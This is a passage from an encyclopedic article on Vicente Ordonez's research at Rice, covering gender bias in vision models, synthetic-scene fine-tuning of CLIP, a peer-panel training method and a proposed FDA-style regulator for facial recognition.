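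All of these gaps come from one set of sentences, and Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that such results depend heavily on the choice of dataset and metric. WinoBias does measure how well a program performs a task, which they want to see more often. About a third of the 36 papers they reviewed measured only a model's internal representations, which makes it hard to say whom the bias would harm.

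In one experiment they compared such an internal measure with several models' bias in predicting people's occupations from short biographies. When they took both measurements on the biographies, the internal measure accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the models' bias (*r*² = 0.567). When they took the internal measurement on WinoBias instead, it accounted for 2.5 per cent. In another experiment they kept the model fixed and removed biographies from the test set until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. One standard measure of unfairness fell from 2.27 to 0.35, while another rose from 1.94 to 9.15.

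## Research at Rice and public statements

In his CAREER project, Ordonez aims to teach computers new visual concepts without a large set of labelled pictures for each one. In his 2021 interview with Rice University, he said his lab would use natural language as well as images, and would correct the computer's mistakes, much as an adult teaches a child. He gave the example of searching for a picture of a brown dog on a table with a white cat underneath. Programs could already find dogs and cats, but this search also depends on each animal's colour and position.

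Ordonez said he believed compositional models would also reduce some of the errors that come from biased training data. If the training photographs show many women holding babies and few men doing so, a program may recognise a baby in a woman's arms but miss one in a man's. A model that learned "baby", "man" and "holding" as separate parts might recognise the combination even if it had rarely seen it. None of the three Rice studies described below tested this prediction. A test would compare a model's errors on babies held by men with its errors on babies held by women.

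### Learning relations from synthetic scenes

Of the three, *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data*, by Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues (2023), is closest to the project's aim. They worked mainly with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP learned by matching images to captions in large random batches. If only one picture in a batch contains a dog and a table, the model can match that picture to its caption from the nouns alone, so training does little to teach it which of the two is on top.

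As a remedy, the researchers created pictures that contain the same objects in different arrangements. Real photographs like this are hard to collect, so they built scenes in a 3D simulator. They placed up to eight objects and four human figures in each scene, varied their properties, animated the figures and recorded the results from several viewpoints. The simulator records the position of everything in a scene, so a simple set of grammatical rules could turn this data into detailed captions. This produced 767,738 pairs of images and captions without anyone labeling a picture.

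The next step was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning on artificial scenes can damage what a model has learned from real ones, so the researchers left CLIP's original weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and trained a small addition to them:

*W*\* = *W* + *AB*

Here *W* is an original table of weights, and *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. With the study's setting, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would require training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers also made the synthetic images look more like real video frames and split captions that were too long for CLIP into shorter pieces.

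They tested the model on real photographs. In VL-Checklist, a model chooses between a correct caption and one with a single word changed. ARO tests relations, attributes and word order. Winoground has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Checklist, relations | 63.6 | 69.4 |
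| VL-Checklist, attributes | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| ARO, average | 57.2 | 67.1 |
| Winoground, all pairings correct | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| General recognition, 21 tasks | 56.1 | 55.3 |

The model became better at relations and lost little of its general ability, but it got only six more of Winoground's 400 items right. It still did worse than chance on this test, where a model must score both correct pairings above both wrong ones to get an item right. Random scores would do that about 17 per cent of the time.

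The gains also depended on what was in the scenes. The VL-Checklist score for relations rose to at most 65.0 when scenes contained only people or only objects, and to 69.4 when they contained both. Varying the objects' colours at random made the results worse. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues suspect that the model learned the wrong colours for real objects from the oddly coloured ones.

The researchers also chose the gender of the human figures at random, which should have weakened any link between gender and particular objects in the new images. But they did not report results by gender, so the study doesn't show whether this changed any associations that CLIP already had.

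### Gender bias before and after fine-tuning

*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) examined what happens to such associations. Jaspreet Ranjit, of the University of Southern California, wrote it with Baishakhi Ray, Tianlu Wang and Ordonez. The paper came out of Ordonez and Ray's project on bias in generic image models, whose grant also helped pay for the work on synthetic scenes.

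The researchers collected photographs of objects alone, with a man and with a woman. One set had 206 images from MS-COCO, featuring objects including cars, refrigerators and surfboards. Another had 1,925 images from Open Images, a larger and less carefully labelled collection. They ran the photographs through six pretrained models and compared the lists of numbers each model produced. A model associated cars more strongly with men if its numbers for a car alone were closer to those for a car with a man than to those for a car with a woman.

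They then fine-tuned each model to recognise objects and repeated the measurements. Their bias transfer score is the Spearman correlation between the similarities before and after fine-tuning, which compares their rank order. A score of 1 means the order stayed the same, and a score near 0 means the two orders are almost unrelated. The table gives the scores for comparisons involving gender.

| Model | Images used in pretraining | Score after fine-tuning on MS-COCO | Score after fine-tuning on Open Images |
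|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 million, labelled | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 1 million, labelled | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT-M | 20 million, labelled | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with web text | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | 1 million, unlabelled | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | 1 million, unlabelled | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models pretrained on large datasets with labels or text tend to keep their associations more than models trained without labels. The evidence on the latter group is thin. MoCo fits the pattern, but SimCLR, also trained without labels, kept its associations about as much as BiT-M did after fine-tuning on MS-COCO, an exception the researchers acknowledge.

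Five of the six scores were lower after fine-tuning on Open Images, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's size. They advise developers with a small dataset to choose their pretrained model with particular care, because fine-tuning may leave more of the model's biases in place. The test photographs also differed between the two columns, so size may not be the only reason for the drop.

A gender gap can disappear during fine-tuning even when a model's overall transfer score is high. Before fine-tuning on MS-COCO, BiT-M placed images of cars with men closer to images of cars alone than it placed images of cars with women. After fine-tuning, the two distances were about equal, although the model's overall transfer score was 0.80.

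A separate test measured stereotypes more directly, by checking whether a model placed cars closer to men, and fashion items closer to women, than the reverse. Before fine-tuning, BiT-M, CLIP and MoCo showed this pattern clearly, ResNet18 showed it weakly, and the other two had no statistically significant link. After fine-tuning on Open Images, all six showed it clearly. When surfboards replaced cars, MoCo's link disappeared, CLIP's weakened and BiT-M's grew stronger. Fine-tuning can therefore remove one stereotype from a model while adding another.

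The study measures a model's internal numbers rather than its mistakes, and Orgad and Belinkov's results for text models show that the two can be only loosely related. The study also relies on the gender that annotators perceived, and it mostly covers a handful of everyday objects.

### A panel of models

The 2021 plan had people correcting the computer, but in a later project, which the CAREER Award helped fund, models correct one another. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts with three vision-language models of similar ability. They have the same image-reading component and training data, but each is built on a different language model. The inspiration was a class of students working through exercises without an answer key.

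Each round of training has five steps:

1. Give all three models the same image and question, without the correct answer.
2. Have each model write 15 answers, for a total of 45.
3. Have every model rate each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Add up the five ratings, divide by 25, and average the results from the three models.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the question if the best answer scores below 0.85.
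5. Train all three models on these pairs, and start the next round with the updated models.

The training in step 5 minimises

−log σ(β(*a*₁ − *a*₂) − γ)

where *a*₁ measures how probable the model finds the winning answer, averaged over its length, and *a*₂ does the same for the losing one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β scales the difference, and γ sets a target for how far ahead the winner should be. In effect, the model learns to make the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely.

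Three rounds, each with about 300,000 pairs, raised the models' average score on 15 tests from about 48 to 57 per cent. One of the models, trained instead on the dataset's own answers to 900,000 questions, reached only 54. Hernandez and colleagues describe those answers as short and noisy, which may be why the panel's judgements worked better. With the panel's judgements, the same model improved by an average of 16.5 points on the four tests that had training examples in the researchers' data, compared with about 7 on the other eleven. It rose only from 86.1 to 87.0 on a test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture.

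In another experiment, the researchers added a fourth model with little or no training in reading text in images. It improved at this task by learning from the other models, so the method can teach a model a skill it lacks.

Nobody checks the ratings during training, and the scoring favours length and difficulty even when a question needs neither. The judges' instructions define 5 for verbosity as "highly detailed and verbose" and 5 for complexity as expert-level language. A short, plain answer with full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence could score 17 out of 25, or 0.68, and fall below the cutoff. A long, technical answer rated 2 for correctness and 5 for everything else would score 0.88, though it would still have to beat the other 44 answers.

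Averaging three ratings helps only when the models make different mistakes, and models with the same training data could make the same ones. If all three assumed that a nurse in a photograph was a woman, for example, nothing in the loop would correct them. The 15 tests compare the finished models' answers with known ones, but they cover general knowledge, charts, reading and similar skills, and none is designed to measure gender bias.

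Much of the lab's other recent work is on generating images, video and sound. According to the group's *News and Announcements*, three members wrote a paper for the 2026 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision about evaluating image generators with a conditional Fréchet distance. A Fréchet distance measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, and the conditional version also accounts for the written prompts. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists ten by Ordonez from 2024 and 2025, and none has "bias" or "gender" in its title. The index is incomplete, but the list suggests that bias has become a smaller part of his research.

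### Public statements

Ordonez's best-known public remarks concern the 2017 gender-bias paper. GenderAvenger's *Machines Taught By Photos Learn a Sexist View of Women* reproduced a passage from *WIRED* in which he said that in autumn 2016 he had noticed his image-recognition software associating kitchens with women more often than with men. This made him wonder whether he and other researchers were unconsciously building bias into their software. The Washington Examiner's *‘Gender bias’?* reported the same concern, but its headline had him calling artificial intelligence sexist, which was blunter than the question he had raised.

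He joined a panel on bias in machine learning at a 2018 conference on diversity in computing, which he also helped organise, and a panel on AI ethics in 2019.

His most detailed statement on regulation is *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a white paper he wrote with three other researchers. It calls for a new US federal office to oversee facial recognition, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The MacArthur Foundation funded the work through a grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

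Under the proposal, a manufacturer would state what its product is for and present evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. A panel of experts would then approve or reject it. The requirements would depend on the risk:

- Software that sorts personal photographs would be low-risk, and might need no approval for each place where someone uses it.
- A public kiosk that screens faces for signs of illness would be medium-risk. It might need separate certification for regions with different populations.
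- Facial recognition on police body cameras would be high-risk. It might need approval of the product, approval by the affected communities, and training and certification for each officer.

Makers of higher-risk systems would also have to report errors and harms. Learned-Miller and colleagues left room for outright bans on some uses.

They argue for a permanent office because each alternative leaves gaps. Voluntary principles lack outside enforcement, and companies' interests do not always match the public's. City and state laws cover only some places and uses, and many are temporary bans, so lawmakers may have to assemble the necessary expertise again when the bans expire. Better accuracy would not solve everything either, since an accurate system can still be used for mass surveillance.

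The white paper is especially critical of relying on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. A system that does well on clear mugshots may fail on blurred body-camera footage, and developers can tune a product to a test that has been public for years. The researchers wrote that a poor result is a warning, but that "good performance on a benchmark is not a green light."

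They acknowledged that parts of the technology industry oppose regulation, saying it slows innovation. They also did not settle major questions, including where in the government the office would sit and exactly what tests it would require. They thought their approach could be a model for regulating AI more generally, but left that discussion for later.

Later in 2020, Ordonez commented on REVISE, a program that searches image collections for possible biases, in Princeton University's *Tool helps clear biases from computer vision*. He had no part in the research. In one collection, REVISE found that men pictured with an organ were usually playing it, while women were often just in the same room. Ordonez called tools and benchmarks "an important step" because they help researchers catch biases earlier and reconsider how they collect data. His comment is compatible with the white paper, because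 a test can reveal a problem early without being enough to justify selling a product.

The same article describes another Princeton study, which compared four ways of reducing bias and found that adversarial training, the remedy Ordonez and his colleagues had proposed in 2018, harmed overall performance. A method that explicitly took gender into account did much better.

Ordonez also appeared in *La Era de la Inteligencia Artificial*, an 18-minute Telemundo documentary that won a regional Emmy. Rice University's *Rice experts featured in Emmy Award-winning documentary on AI impact* describes the views of the documentary's four Rice participants as a group, saying they discussed the risks of letting AI make decisions and stressed transparency, responsible use and sharing the benefits fairly. A search found no statements by Ordonez himself on catastrophic risk from AI, or on AI safety in that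 sense.

Ordonez's posts on Bluesky are more about using AI than about its dangers. In November 2024 he recommended writing tests before asking a language model for code, a practice his group had studied in programs that answer questions about images. In January 2025 he welcomed open-source language models that matched the best proprietary ones, naming DeepSeek and Llama 3. Two weeks earlier, he had written that language models had not yet made him feel much more productive, and wondered what easy task he should be giving them.
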